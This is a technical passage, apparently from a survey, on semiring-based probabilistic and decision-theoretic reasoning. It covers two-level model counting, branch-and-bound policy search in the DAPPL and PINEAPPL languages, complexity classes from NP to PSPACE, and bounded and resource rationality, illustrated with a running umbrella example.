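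Belle and De Raedt's own example has the same difficulty. A robot has moved from position 1 to 2 to 3, and the prior probability that it needs repairs is 0.7. It fits a straight line that predicts each position from the one before, and uses the line to predict its next step. By assumption, it needs repairs if and only if that step differs from its first one. The first component of each count is the minimum error of the fit, and the second is a sum of probabilities. The line "next position = last position + 1" fits perfectly and predicts another step of 1. Belle and De Raedt therefore give a count of (0, 0) for needing repairs and (0, 0.3) for not needing them, and conclude that the robot certainly does not need repairs.

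Their definition does not produce these numbers, because it adds over every possible line, including those that fit badly. Suppose the slope and the intercept can each be 0, 1 or 2. Eight of the nine lines then predict a step other than 1, and each adds 0.7 to the weight of needing repairs. The count for needing repairs is (1, 5.6), and the probability of needing none is 0.3/5.9, or about 5%. To get the published answer, the robot must first find the best line and then compute probabilities with that line alone, a nested calculation that the definition does not provide. Belle and De Raedt mention branch-and-bound search as one possible way to solve such combinations.

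### Deciding the actions first

Kiesel, Totis and Kimmig (2022), in *Efficient Knowledge Compilation Beyond Weighted Model Counting*, make the nesting explicit. Their method, two-level algebraic model counting, divides the variables into an outer group and an inner group, each with its own semiring. The umbrella problem takes four steps:

1. Make the umbrella the outer variable, and put the weather and the rewards in the inner group.
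2. For each value of the outer variable, do an ordinary count over the inner group in the expectation semiring. The results are (1, −3.5) and (1, −10).
3. Convert each result into a value of the outer semiring by keeping only its second number.
4. Combine the converted values with the outer addition, which is max. The answer is −3.5.

The outer values can also carry a list of the choices made, so the method returns the best action along with its value. The outer addition can be an ordinary sum instead of a maximum. In another of their examples, the inner count finds the number of solutions that satisfy a query and the total number of solutions, the conversion divides the first by the second, and the outer count adds up probabilities. *Solving Decision Theory Problems with Probabilistic Answer Set Programming* (2024) uses the same two levels, with decisions in the outer group, for logic programs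 that can have several solutions.

Kiesel and colleagues prove that a single pass through a circuit gives the right answer if the outer variables come first. However, this ordering can make the circuit much larger. Suppose there are *n* pairs of variables, and the two variables in each pair always have the same value. An unrestricted circuit can process one pair at a time, so its size is proportional to *n*. But if one variable from each pair is in the outer group, a circuit that tests all the outer variables first needs a separate node for each of their 2^*n* assignments, which is over a million when *n* is 20.

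In this example the restriction is unnecessary, because fixing the outer member of a pair also fixes its partner. Kiesel and colleagues therefore treat an inner variable as an outer one once the outer variables determine its value, which makes the small circuit usable again. The answer stays correct if converting a product gives the same result as multiplying the converted factors. They show that this condition holds for marginal MAP and, in the usual kind of decision program, for expected utility.

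In tests with a five-minute limit per problem, success depended heavily on width, a measure of how densely the variables were connected. The solvers finished 822 of 825 problems with width up to 20, 118 of 219 with width from 21 to 40, and 7 of 353 above that. The relaxed order clearly helped one of the two compilers on grid problems, where the outer variables determine many others, but made little difference on the rest.

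### Bounding partial policies

Cho and colleagues leave the order of the variables unconstrained and use the resulting wrong answer as a bound. By the inequality above, taking maxima too early never underestimates what a policy can achieve. The 1 from the faulty circuit is therefore an upper bound on the true maximum, and it takes only one pass to compute. The same method gives an upper bound for a partial policy, which fixes some decisions and leaves others open.

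Bounds on pairs need two kinds of comparison. Under the first, one pair is below another only if neither of its numbers is larger, so (0.5, 1) and (1, 0) are incomparable. Any two pairs still have a join, which is the smallest pair at least as large as both, and here it is (1, 1). The algorithm uses joins to compute bounds. The second comparison ranks pairs by utility first, so it can rank any two complete policies. It places (0.5, 1) above (1, 0) because utility is the second number. A branch-and-bound semiring has both comparisons, and they must never contradict each other.

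The search goes as follows:

1. Start with every decision open and no best value.
2. Pick an open decision and fix one of its options.
3. Evaluate the circuit. Fixed decisions follow the chosen option, and open ones take the join of their branches. The result is an upper bound on every way of completing the policy.
4. If the bound is no higher than the best value so far, discard all these completions at once.
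5. Otherwise go back to step 2 with the next open decision. If none is open, the evaluation used no joins and the bound is the policy's exact value, so keep it if it is the best yet.
6. Do the same for the remaining options, and return the best value at the end.

Suppose the person must also decide whether to wear boots, which add 2 to the payoff in rain and subtract 1 on a dry day, and that the circuit tests the weather first. If the person takes the umbrella and the choice of boots is still open, the bound is 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × (−5) = −3.3. There is no earlier value to compare this with, so the search continues and finds exact values of −4.2 with boots and −3.5 without them. If the person leaves the umbrella, the bound is 0.1 × (−98) + 0.9 × 0 = −9.8. This is below −3.5, so the algorithm prunes both remaining policies without evaluating them.

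Observations complicate the bounds because conditioning turns expected utility into a fraction whose denominator is the probability of the observation. If the numerator is positive, an upper bound on the fraction requires a lower bound on the denominator. The algorithm computes this lower bound from the same circuit by taking the smaller of each pair of numbers at every open decision. If the numerator is negative, the algorithm divides by an upper bound on the denominator instead.

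Cho and colleagues prove that the search always finds the best policy, but they do not claim that it is always fast. If the search cannot discard anything, it visits every policy, and 20 yes-or-no decisions give more than a million policies.

### DAPPL and its benchmarks

Cho and colleagues built DAPPL, a language for decisions, on this algorithm. Its programs contain random choices, decisions, rewards and observations. The umbrella program draws the weather first and chooses whether to take the umbrella on a later line, but its value is still −3.5 because DAPPL maximises over policies for the whole program. To represent someone who can see the rain, the programmer writes a separate choice in each branch of "if rainy", and the value becomes 1. All variables must have finitely many values, and every loop must have a fixed length.

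The tests compared DAPPL with ProbLog 2, a probabilistic logic language that tries every policy, and with an earlier decisions-first method by Derkinderen and De Raedt. Three of the tasks were adapted from standard Bayesian networks by turning some variables into decisions and attaching random rewards to the outcomes. In others, a robot that sometimes moved in the wrong direction had to reach a goal on a grid while avoiding traps. The time limit was five minutes.

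| Task | DAPPL | ProbLog 2 | Decisions first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake network | 1.0 ms | 15.2 ms | 19.4 ms |
| Asia network | 1.4 ms | 28.6 ms | 86.5 ms |
| Survey network | 8.3 ms | 319 ms | 16.5 s |
| 3 × 3 grid, 4 moves | 19 ms | 3.9 s | 183 ms |
| 4 × 4 grid, 4 moves | 24.5 s | timed out | 82.8 s |
| 5 × 5 grid, 3 moves | 21.0 s | timed out | 24.6 s |
| 5 × 5 grid, 4 moves | timed out | timed out | timed out |

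On the Survey network, DAPPL was about 2,000 times as fast as the decisions-first method. It discarded partial policies only 3.4 times per problem on average, so most of the speedup probably came from leaving the variable order free, which allows smaller circuits. These networks are small, with at most eight variables each.

DAPPL did worse on two families of problems designed to scale up. One was a series of coin flips with a separate choice after each, and the other was a search for a faulty router in a network. Many policies had similar values, so the bounds ruled out few of them, and DAPPL was only slightly better or worse than its competitors. The decisions-first method did particularly well on these problems because the decisions were almost separate from the rest of the problem, and moving them to the front simplified the circuit. When the router search allowed several attempts, DAPPL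 solved larger problems than the decisions-first method, but both soon timed out. DAPPL's results there also depended heavily on the random rewards and on which decision it branched on first.

On the grids, a specialised method called value iteration is much faster than all three systems and solves problems of this size in microseconds. The robot knows where it is before each move, so value iteration can alternate between taking a maximum over moves and an average over slips while storing one number per square. This works well when there are few states and many steps. It becomes impractical when a state consists of many variables, as in a large Bayesian network, and DAPPL is meant for such problems.

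### Marginal MAP

Marginal MAP also puts a maximum outside a sum, but the values are probabilities instead of utilities. In the "p or q" example, the three possible worlds have weights 3 (both true), 4 (only p) and 6 (only q). Finding the most probable value of p means summing over q and then maximising over p, which gives max(3 + 4, 6) = 7. Guessing that p is true is therefore right with probability 7/13, or 54%. Maximising over p first gives 6 when q is true and 4 when q is false, which sum to 10. The chance of guessing p correctly after learning q is therefore 10/13, or 77%.

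The branch-and-bound algorithm works here too, with ordinary numbers in place of pairs. PINEAPPL, a second language by Cho and colleagues, lets a program compute the most probable values of some variables and use them in later steps. In their example, half of all people have a disease, and headaches occur in 70% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. Given a headache, the probability of disease is 0.35/0.40 = 0.875 (the paper prints 0.92), so the program diagnoses the disease. With that diagnosis fixed, it computes the probability of complications, which is 0.4 for a healthy person with this diagnosis and 0 for a sick one. Over the whole population, the probability is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

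Cho and colleagues again compared PINEAPPL with ProbLog. On two of the four Bayesian networks, Alarm and Insurance, ProbLog finished no marginal MAP queries in the time allowed, while PINEAPPL solved queries on both. ProbLog is a weak baseline because it tries every assignment. Cho and colleagues did not test PINEAPPL against specialised solvers because, they said, their algorithm reduces for ordinary numbers to one that Huang, Chavira and Darwiche published in 2006.

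The newer result concerns programs that contain many such questions in sequence. PINEAPPL compiles the program up to the first question, computes the answer, then continues from the same circuit with that answer fixed. Without this staging, the number of recompilations would grow exponentially with the number of questions. In a test with up to 140 questions and a fixed number of new variables before each, the running time grew with the square of the number of questions.

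## How hard each kind of reasoning is

DAPPL and both of its competitors ran out of time on a 5 × 5 grid with four moves. Complexity theory explains why good software can fail on small problems. It groups problems by how the time or memory they need grows with their size in the worst case, and treats polynomial growth as manageable. Logic, probability and optimisation can differ greatly in difficulty, even where one formula covers all three, and problems that mix them are usually harder still.

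### From satisfiability to PSPACE

NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. Satisfiability is the standard example. Finding a world that meets a thousand constraints may take a long search, but checking a proposed world is quick. Satisfiability is also NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and every other problem in NP translates into it efficiently. Finding the best world takes only a few more yes-or-no questions like these. If the weights are 3, 4 and 6, a program can check whether any world weighs at least 5 (yes), at least 7 (no) and at least 6 (yes), which shows that the best world weighs 6.

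#P ("sharp P") contains the problems of counting such proofs. Counting the worlds that satisfy a formula is #P-complete, and exact probabilistic inference is about equally hard, because a conditional probability is one weighted count divided by another. A satisfiability solver could find the worlds one at a time, but there may be exponentially many.

Marginal MAP and maximum expected utility combine a search with a count. To find out whether any policy averages at least −5, one can guess a policy and then compute its average payoff. In the umbrella example the answer is yes, since taking the umbrella averages −3.5. Problems of this form make up the class NP^PP. PP consists of yes-or-no versions of counting problems, such as whether more than half of all worlds satisfy a formula. The superscript means that the checking program can get the answer to any PP question in one step.

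Guessing a policy works only if the policy is short enough to write down. Suppose the person looks at the sky on 30 mornings and decides each time whether to take an umbrella, which may get left at work. The last decision can depend on about a billion sequences of skies. A program can still explore the tree of choices and chance events one path at a time, reusing the same memory for each. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. In 1985 Christos Papadimitriou proved that stochastic satisfiability, in which choices alternate with coin tosses, is PSPACE-complete.

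Most researchers believe that these classes differ and that none of their complete problems has a polynomial-time solution. But nobody has proved even that NP contains problems outside P, the class of yes-or-no problems solvable in polynomial time, a question open since 1971 (Maier, 2026, *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*). In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) puts the probability that P and NP differ at 96%.

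The classes describe the hardest problems of each size, and many real problems are easier. In the weather chain, deciding, counting and maximising all took the same 15 steps. Marginal MAP benefits less from simple structure. James Park and Adnan Darwiche proved in 2004 that it is still NP-complete in networks without loops, where computing a single probability is easy.

### One formula, several levels of difficulty

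Satisfiability becomes easy if every constraint mentions at most two literals. "No rain or an umbrella" means both "if it rains, there is an umbrella" and "if there is no umbrella, it isn't raining". A program can follow these implications from literal to literal. The constraints can't all be satisfied only if some variable implies its negation and the negation implies the variable.

Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is easy. Suppose a host is drawing up a guest list, and certain pairs of people refuse to meet. Each refusal is a two-literal constraint, "not A or not B". An acceptable list always exists, because inviting nobody breaks no constraint. Yet Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that counting the acceptable lists is #P-complete. Finding the longest list is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. With four people in a row, where only neighbours refuse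 to meet, there are eight acceptable lists and the longest has two names. These answers are easy to work out for a row, but no fast method is known for arbitrary patterns of refusals. Researchers are still looking for faster ways to count, as in *New Algorithms for #2-SAT and #3-SAT* (2025).

Optimising is not always hard when counting is. Suppose *n* people must share out *n* umbrellas, and each will accept only some of them. If Ann accepts umbrellas 1 and 2, Ben accepts any, and Cara accepts 2 and 3, there are three allocations that suit everyone. The same sum of products covers several questions about the allocations:

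| Semiring | Question | Steps in the best known methods |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean | Does any allocation suit everyone? | polynomial in *n* |
| Min-plus | What does the cheapest one cost? | about *n*³ |
| Arithmetic with 1 + 1 = 0 | Is the number of allocations odd? | at most about *n*³ |
| Counting | How many allocations are there? | about 2^*n* |

Mathematicians call this sum the permanent. The determinant, which is easy to compute, is the same sum except that half of the products have a minus sign. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, adding and subtracting are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and the parity question is easy.

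In ordinary arithmetic the permanent is harder. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that no polynomial-size circuit of additions, multiplications and constants can compute it, confirming a conjecture Valiant made in the 1970s. Aaronson notes that the proven lower bound on circuit size grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential, so it is still far below the 2^*n* of the best known method.

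Mark Jerrum and Marc Snir showed in 1982 that a circuit using only a semiring's two operations needs exponential size to compute the permanent, whether those operations are + and × or min and +. Knowledge compilation produces circuits of this kind, so a language that compiled every problem once and then swapped semirings would take exponential time to find the cheapest allocation. A specialised program avoids this limit by subtracting costs, which the semiring axioms don't provide for, and needs about *n*³ steps.

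### Hardness and the information in a value

Eiter and Kiesel looked for a general rule for which semirings make problems hard. They defined an imaginary computer, the semiring Turing machine, that follows many branches at once and gives each step a weight from the semiring. It multiplies the weights along each branch and adds the results. For "p or q", each branch covers one of the four worlds, and the branch that breaks the constraint gets weight zero. The output is 13 in ordinary arithmetic and 6 in max-times.

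NP(R) is the class of functions that such a machine can compute in polynomial time over a semiring R. It corresponds to NP for Boolean values and to #P for whole numbers. Eiter and Kiesel argued that algebraic model counting and several older frameworks for weighted constraints are all complete for NP(R) over every commutative semiring. So none of these frameworks is inherently harder than another over the same semiring.

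*Fagin's Theorem for Semiring Turing Machines* (Badia, Droste, Eiter and colleagues, 2025) closed a gap in the proof. The original machine could lose its place in a long unbroken run of weights, because it had finitely many states and no way to mark a position. In the new version, every weight shares its cell with a symbol that the machine can overwrite. The links to NP, #P and other standard classes still hold. Ronald Fagin had proved that the problems in NP are exactly those one can state in logic with a formula beginning "there is a relation such that". The paper also generalised this theorem, replacing "there is" with semiring addition.

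Both versions of the machine can use each intermediate result only once. Without that rule, a machine could start with 2 and square it repeatedly, reaching 2^(2^*n*), a number with exponentially many digits, in *n* steps. *Logic and Computation through the Lens of Semirings* (2025) and *Logical Approaches to Non-deterministic Polynomial Time over Semirings* (2025) allow reuse, but their complexity classes contain only yes-or-no problems, so neither paper has a direct counterpart to #P.

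According to Eiter and Kiesel, difficulty depends most on what happens when the semiring's one is repeatedly added to itself. Apart from a trivial semiring with a single value, there are four possibilities.

| Sums of ones | Example | Comparable class | What it reveals about "p or q" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle on one value | Boolean, max-times, min-plus | NP | some world satisfies it |
| Cycle back to zero | arithmetic with 1 + 1 = 0 | Mod₂P (parity) | the number of worlds is odd |
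| Leave zero for good, then cycle | pairs of the two examples above | NP and Mod₂P together | both of these facts |
| Never repeat | counting, probability | #P | there are three worlds |

With a cycle of length *p*, the question is whether *p* divides the number of worlds, and the class is Mod*p*P. The tightest results assume that the semiring's values have an efficient encoding and that every weight is zero or a sum of ones. Arbitrary weights can make problems harder. Every non-trivial semiring leads to problems at least as hard as NP or one of the Mod*p*P classes, so changing the semiring never makes the general problem easy.

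Eiter and Kiesel cited the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI and Anthropic have since refuted, to argue that such problems have no polynomial-time solution. The hypothesis was that satisfiability with three literals per clause takes exponential time. Refuting it does not provide a polynomial-time method, and the weaker assumption that NP-complete problems have no efficient randomised algorithm is enough here.

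The four groups reflect how much information a value keeps. Someone who knows that three worlds satisfy "p or q" can work out that at least one does and that the number is odd, but can't recover the count from either fact. In general, if a map from one semiring onto another preserves both operations and is easy to compute in both directions, a solver for the first also works for the second.

Polynomials keep the most information. If p and not-p have weights *a* and *b*, and q and not-q have weights *c* and *d*, the count of "p or q" is *ac* + *ad* + *bc*. Substituting 1, 2, 3 and 4 gives 13, and replacing + with max gives 6. But the polynomial has one term for each satisfying world, so it can be exponentially long. Eiter and Kiesel observe that knowledge compilation is in effect a search for a compact form of such a polynomial, which may hold far more information than a given question requires.

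### Answering one kind of question with a solver for another

A program that can count solutions exactly can do much more than decide satisfiability. Toda proved in 1989 that one call to an exact counter is enough to answer, in polynomial time, any question with a fixed number of alternations between "there is" and "for every", such as whether there is a plan that works for every kind of weather. The proof first adds random constraints that often leave exactly one solution, which turns "is there a solution?" into "is the number of solutions odd?". It then uses arithmetic to combine the answers for all the random choices into a single large count.

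Random constraints also help in the other direction, as long as an approximate count will do. The method, which goes back to work by Larry Stockmeyer in the early 1980s, needs only a satisfiability solver:

1. Pick each variable with probability 1/2, toss a coin for "odd" or "even", and require the number of true variables among those picked to match. Any given solution survives with probability 1/2.
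2. Add more constraints of this kind until the solver can list all the solutions that are left.
3. Double the number left once for each constraint.

Suppose a formula has 1,048,576 solutions and 15 parity constraints leave 31 of them. Multiplying 31 by 2^15 gives an estimate of 1,015,808, which is 3% too low. Errors at this setting are typically up to 18%, and taking the median of several runs makes large errors rare. Supratik Chakraborty, Kuldeep Meel and Moshe Vardi built a practical counter, ApproxMC, on this idea in 2013. Its estimate falls within a chosen factor of the true count with a chosen probability, though long parity constraints can slow the solver. Approximate counting is thus much closer in difficulty to deciding satisfiability than exact counting is.

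An approximate count is often enough to make a decision. Taking the umbrella brings an average gain of 1 from rainy days and an average loss of 4.5 from dry ones, for a total of −3.5. If each figure were off by 10%, the total would still be far above the −10 for leaving it at home. If the gain were 1,000 and the loss 1,003.5, the total would be the same, but errors of 10% could shift it by about 200, enough to change the decision. Deciding which of two counts is larger is a PP problem in general, so approximate counting cannot replace exact counting for that task.

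Maximisation can also produce samples. The Gumbel-max trick adds random noise to the logarithm of each world's weight and selects the world with the largest total. The noise is −log(−log *u*), where *u* is a fresh random number between 0 and 1 for each world. Here is one possible draw for the three worlds that satisfy "p or q".

| World | Weight | Log weight | *u* | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
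| p and q | 3 | 1.10 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 1.47 |
| p and not-q | 4 | 1.39 | 0.8 | 1.50 | 2.89 |
| not-p and q | 6 | 1.79 | 0.3 | −0.19 | 1.61 |

This draw selects the world of weight 4. The worlds of weight 3, 4 and 6 are selected with probabilities of exactly 3/13, 4/13 and 6/13, because picking the largest total is the same as picking the smallest value of −log(*u*) divided by the weight. These values behave like the waiting times of three alarms that ring randomly at rates of 3, 4 and 6 per hour, and the chance that an alarm rings first is its share of the combined rate. The average winning total is log 13 plus a constant of about 0.577, so a program that only maximises can estimate the sum of the weights.

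The same trick reproduces the soft umbrella choice. If the person adds ten times this noise to the expected utilities of −3.5 and −10 and chooses the option with the larger total, they take the umbrella with probability 0.657, as the free-energy agent did with β = 0.1.

This is difficult because every world needs its own noise, and the number of worlds grows exponentially. Adding noise to each literal instead lets an ordinary optimiser produce the samples, but they are only approximate. In this example, the world where p and q are both true would come up 14% of the time instead of the correct 23%.

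### Solvers behind a shared notation

Changing min to + in one line of a program can therefore turn a problem that takes *n*³ steps into one that takes 2^*n*. Belle and De Raedt suspected that a separate solver for every semiring would be impractical and a single solver for all of them inefficient, so they proposed their mixture of solvers, with strategies suited to a few classes of semirings. Eiter and Kiesel conclude that their four-way division supports this plan, and they provide translations that such solvers could start from. Repeated calls to a satisfiability solver could handle many semirings based on max or min, while sums of probabilities require a counter.

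The pairs used to compute expected utility belong to the counting group, so computing the average payoff of a fixed umbrella policy is no harder in kind than computing a probability. But choosing the best policy means taking a maximum over sums, which the four-way division does not cover. Eiter and Kiesel leave such nested problems to future work. *New Perspectives on Semiring Applications to Dynamic Programming* (2025) suggests extending semirings to harder classes, up to PSPACE, but does not develop the idea.

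A related problem is checking that a program simplified by a compiler is equivalent to the original. Van Koevering, Różowski and Silva (2025) point out in *Weighted GKAT* that, for programs with weighted branches, the semiring determines whether any algorithm can decide equivalence. For a broad class of semirings, they give an algorithm for a stricter kind of equivalence, in which the two programs must match at every step. If the number of conditions the programs test is fixed, the algorithm's running time grows only slightly faster than the cube of the programs' length.

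## Limited computation as part of rationality

An agent that faces a hard decision problem often has to act before it can finish an exact calculation. Classical decision theory gives it little help, because the theory compares actions by their expected utilities and ignores the computation needed to work those utilities out. The fourth mode of reasoning, deciding what is worth computing, takes that computation into account. Theories of this mode differ mainly in whether they optimise a single action, the thinking that leads to it, or a whole program.

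### What a calculation is worth

Suppose the person in the umbrella problem already has a sheet of pressure and humidity readings that settle today's weather, but hasn't worked out what they imply. An exact calculation takes five minutes and always gives the right answer. Like a perfect forecast, it raises expected utility from −3.5 to 1, so it is worth 4.5 before costs. A rough calculation takes one minute and is right 90% of the time, whatever the weather. For someone who acts on its verdict, the possibilities are:

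- Rain, correctly predicted: 0.09 × 10 = 0.9
- Rain, missed: 0.01 × (−100) = −1
- No rain, correctly predicted: 0.81 × 0 = 0
- No rain, but the verdict is rain: 0.09 × (−5) = −0.45

These add up to −0.55, so the rough calculation is worth 2.95 before costs. If each minute of calculating costs 0.5 units, the exact calculation costs 2.5 and the rough one 0.5, leaving net gains of 2.0 and 2.45. The rough calculation is therefore better, even though it leads to a soaking on one rainy morning in ten. The value of a computation is this net gain, the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of computing.

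Before costs, a calculation can't lower expected utility if the person uses the result well. This is a form of the principle that a rational agent never turns down free information, known as Good's Principle after the statistician I. J. Good. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, calls the principle Bayesian lore. According to that lore, the supposed exceptions all involve a hidden cost of learning, and once that cost is made explicit, the agent faces an ordinary trade-off.

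A logically omniscient agent would gain nothing from either calculation, because it would already know what the readings imply. The statistician Leonard Savage raised this difficulty in the 1960s with a bet like Hacking's on a remote digit of π. He asked whether the theory could allow for the effort of thinking or whether that would lead to paradox, "as I am inclined to believe but unable to demonstrate" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*). Good replied by making the bet about what an accomplice who knows the digit will say, which the person can coherently doubt even though they can't coherently doubt a mathematical truth.

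Good also worked with "dynamic" probabilities, which can change through thinking alone. *The Algorithmic Mind* (Icard, 2014) builds on this idea and treats a calculation as a question that agents put to themselves. They can't predict the answer, but they may have a good idea of how useful it is likely to be. They can then value the calculation by the same averaging used to value an experiment.

### From good-enough actions to the best program

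Herbert Simon proposed that, instead of maximising, a decision-maker could stop at the first option that is good enough, which he later called satisficing. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1953) gives the example of a house seller who regards $15,000 as acceptable. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller takes the first that reaches this aspiration level, without estimating what later buyers might pay. The level rises when acceptable offers are easy to find and falls when they are rare. Simon argued that some of the constraints on a choice lie "within the skin" of the organism, including its limited power to compute.

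Satisficing can require very little information. If the person with the umbrella accepts any action whose payoff is never below −5, taking the umbrella qualifies and leaving it doesn't, whatever the chance of rain. But the outcome depends heavily on the aspiration level. Someone who wants a payoff of at least 0 on 90% of mornings leaves the umbrella at home and averages −10. Simon's model describes how such a rule works but doesn't determine which standard the person should adopt.

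The word "satisficing" has become ambiguous. Weatherson (2024), in *Ties*, applies it to any search that takes into account the time and effort it takes, while others reserve it for rules with a fixed threshold. In one of Weatherson's examples, a shopper takes the nearest can of chickpeas and ignores the small chance that it has gone bad. Another can might be slightly safer, but comparing them would take more effort than the extra safety is worth.

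Good proposed in 1971 that agents should maximise expected utility after subtracting the cost of deliberation, and called this Type II rationality. The agent optimises a pair, a course of deliberation and the action it leads to. With the numbers above, a Type II agent does the rough calculation and acts on the result. Finding the best pair is difficult because comparing every possible course of deliberation is a second problem, which may be harder than the first.

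Horvitz's 1987 paper *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* made the trade-off explicit for medical software. It divides the "comprehensive value" of a computation into an object-related part, the benefit of knowing more about the patient, and an inference-related part, the loss caused by delay. In the main example, a program estimates the probability that a patient in intensive care has a certain condition. The estimate becomes more precise with time, but the patient is struggling to breathe, so a doctor has specified how quickly an answer loses value. Multiplying the curve for precision by the curve for the doctor's time discount gives a curve with a peak, and the program should stop there even though more computing would improve the estimate.

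The best method depends on how urgent the decision is. When the patient is fairly stable, random simulation reaches the highest comprehensive value. If the patient's oxygen level suddenly becomes critical, a cruder method that analyses only the most important dependencies does better, because its results improve faster at the start. Horvitz used the term "bounded optimality" for choosing the available strategy with the highest comprehensive value.

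Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), made a further change by optimising over programs. They begin by separating two standards that are easy to confuse. A perfectly rational agent makes the best choice at every moment. A calculatively rational agent eventually works out what the best choice was when it began to think. A chess program of the second kind would choose the right move but might take 10^50 times too long. Their own definition is:

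> *l*_opt = the program *l* in *L*_*M* with the highest *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**)

*M* is a particular machine, *L*_*M* is the set of all programs it can run, and **E** is a set of environments with a probability for each. *V* is the average utility of running a program on *M* in those environments, including any losses from slowness. Some program must have the highest *V*, so the standard is always attainable. For example, a chess computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2^67,108,864 different programs. At least one of them has the best expected results under tournament rules, though nobody knows which.

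For simple cases Russell and Subramanian could identify the best program. When time has a fixed price, it is the single procedure with the highest quality minus time cost. The best umbrella program therefore depends on the price of a minute:

| Program | Average payoff before costs | Minutes | Net at 0.2 per minute | Net at 0.5 | Net at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella without calculating | −3.5 | 0 | −3.5 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
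| Rough calculation | −0.55 | 1 | −0.75 | −1.05 | −4.55 |
| Exact calculation | 1 | 5 | 0 | −1.5 | −19 |

The exact calculation is best below about 0.39 per minute, and calculating doesn't pay at all above 2.95.

A deadline can change which program is best. If there is no penalty for taking time but the person has to leave in exactly three minutes, the rough calculation is best. Suppose instead that a taxi is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten minutes, and the person then acts on the best result so far. Doing the rough calculation first and then the exact one averages −0.225. Starting with the exact one averages −1.25, because half the time the taxi arrives before there is any result. One procedure is always enough when the deadline is known, but the order of several procedures matters when it is unknown.

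Outside such simple cases, the best program for a particular machine is usually impossible to find. Russell and Subramanian therefore also define a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program has this property if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it would do at least as well as any rival does on the original machine, for all sufficiently hard problems. Complexity theory similarly ignores constant factors in running time.

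### Resource rationality

The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths turned bounded optimality from a goal for engineers into a method for studying people. In a 2020 article they define the best heuristic for a given brain and situation. With 𝔼 for an average over uncertain quantities, the definition is:

> *h*\*(*s*₀, *B*, *E*) = the *h* in *H*_*B* that maximises 𝔼[*u*(result)] − 𝔼[cost(*t*_*h*, *ρ*, *λ*)]

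- *h* is a heuristic, meaning any procedure for reaching a judgement or decision, and *h*\* is the best one.
- *B* is the brain, and *H*_*B* is the set of heuristics it can carry out.
- *E* is the environment.
- *s*₀ is the starting situation, which combines what the person observes with what the person already believes.
- "Result" is the judgement, decision or change of belief that the heuristic produces, and *u* is its utility.
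- *t*_*h* is the time the heuristic takes.
- *ρ* is the amount of mental resources, such as working memory, that it uses or blocks during that time.
- *λ* is the opportunity cost of one unit of those resources for one unit of time, which is what the person could have gained by using them elsewhere.

Both averages depend on *s*₀, *h*, *B* and *E*. For the rough umbrella calculation at 0.5 per minute, the first average is −0.55 and the second is 0.5, so its score is −0.55 − 0.5 = −1.05.

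The set *H*_*B* matters because it limits the theory to heuristics the brain can carry out. If a brain can count and recall memories but can't apply Bayes' rule, the set doesn't include Bayes' rule, however well the rule would perform. Lieder and Griffiths also give a version in which the heuristic is the best one given what experience and evolution have revealed about the environment, since no brain has adapted to every fact about the world.

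Their method for applying the definition has five steps:

1. Describe the ability under study as a problem, and work out the ideal solution.
2. Propose a set of algorithms the mind might use to approximate that solution, the costs of running them, and the benefit of a closer approximation.
3. Find the algorithm with the best balance of accuracy and cost.
4. Compare its predictions with data on what people do.
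5. Revise the problem or the assumed machinery where the predictions fail, then repeat, or stop if the assumptions are realistic enough.

The second and third steps, the main additions to Anderson's method, produce a procedure that can predict response times and errors as well as final choices. In *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, Ho and Griffiths (2021) recommend the approach to engineers for this reason. A resource-rational model can at least predict which bias will appear in a new situation, which a list of known biases can't do.

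### Computations as actions

In the comparison between the rough and exact calculations, the person picks one and stops. In practice, an agent can look at an intermediate result before deciding whether to go on. A metalevel decision process represents this by treating each computation as an action. The state is the agent's current beliefs. Each computation subtracts a penalty from the agent's utility and changes those beliefs with known probabilities. Stopping is also an action, and its reward is the expected utility of the best choice under the current beliefs.

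Suppose the person can repeat the rough calculation, using a fresh random sample of the readings each time so that the errors are independent. Each repetition reduces the payoff by 0.5. The probability of rain then depends only on the number of "rain" verdicts minus the number of "no rain" verdicts, and working backwards through the states gives the best policy.

| Lead of "rain" verdicts | Probability of rain | Value of stopping now | Value of the best policy |
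|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 8.5 | 8.5 (stop) |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 3.55 (calculate) |
| 0 | 0.10 | −3.5 | −0.41 (calculate) |
| −1 | 0.012 | −1.22 | −0.67 (calculate) |
| −2 | 0.001 | −0.14 | −0.14 (stop) |

The person should keep calculating until one verdict leads by two, which takes 2.4 calculations on average. The net gain over not calculating is 3.09, compared with 2.45 for a single rough calculation. With this penalty for calculating, the exact calculation is never the best next step.

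In the row with a lead of 1, the chance of rain is 50%, so the umbrella is the better choice. One more verdict would move the chance to 90% or back to 10%, and the umbrella is better at both. An agent that looks only one step ahead would therefore see no benefit in another calculation and would stop. The calculation is still worth doing, because if the verdicts differ, the agent returns to a state in which further calculation is worthwhile.

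Some computations are useful because they help choose other computations. In Icard's example, a scientist has to report whether roads will be icy. A report of ice is worth 15 if correct and −20 if wrong, while a report of no ice is worth 10 if correct and −25 if wrong. Ice and no ice are equally likely at first. An exact calculation is 90% reliable but has only a 40% chance of being feasible, while an estimate is 75% reliable. Each reduces the payoff by 2.5. The scientist can also find out in advance whether the exact calculation is feasible, which reduces the payoff by 1.

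Reporting ice without calculating averages −2.5, attempting the exact calculation regardless averages −0.4, and the estimate averages 1.25. Checking feasibility first and then using the better available method averages 2.35. (Icard prints lower values for the last two because of slips in the arithmetic, but the best plan is the same.)

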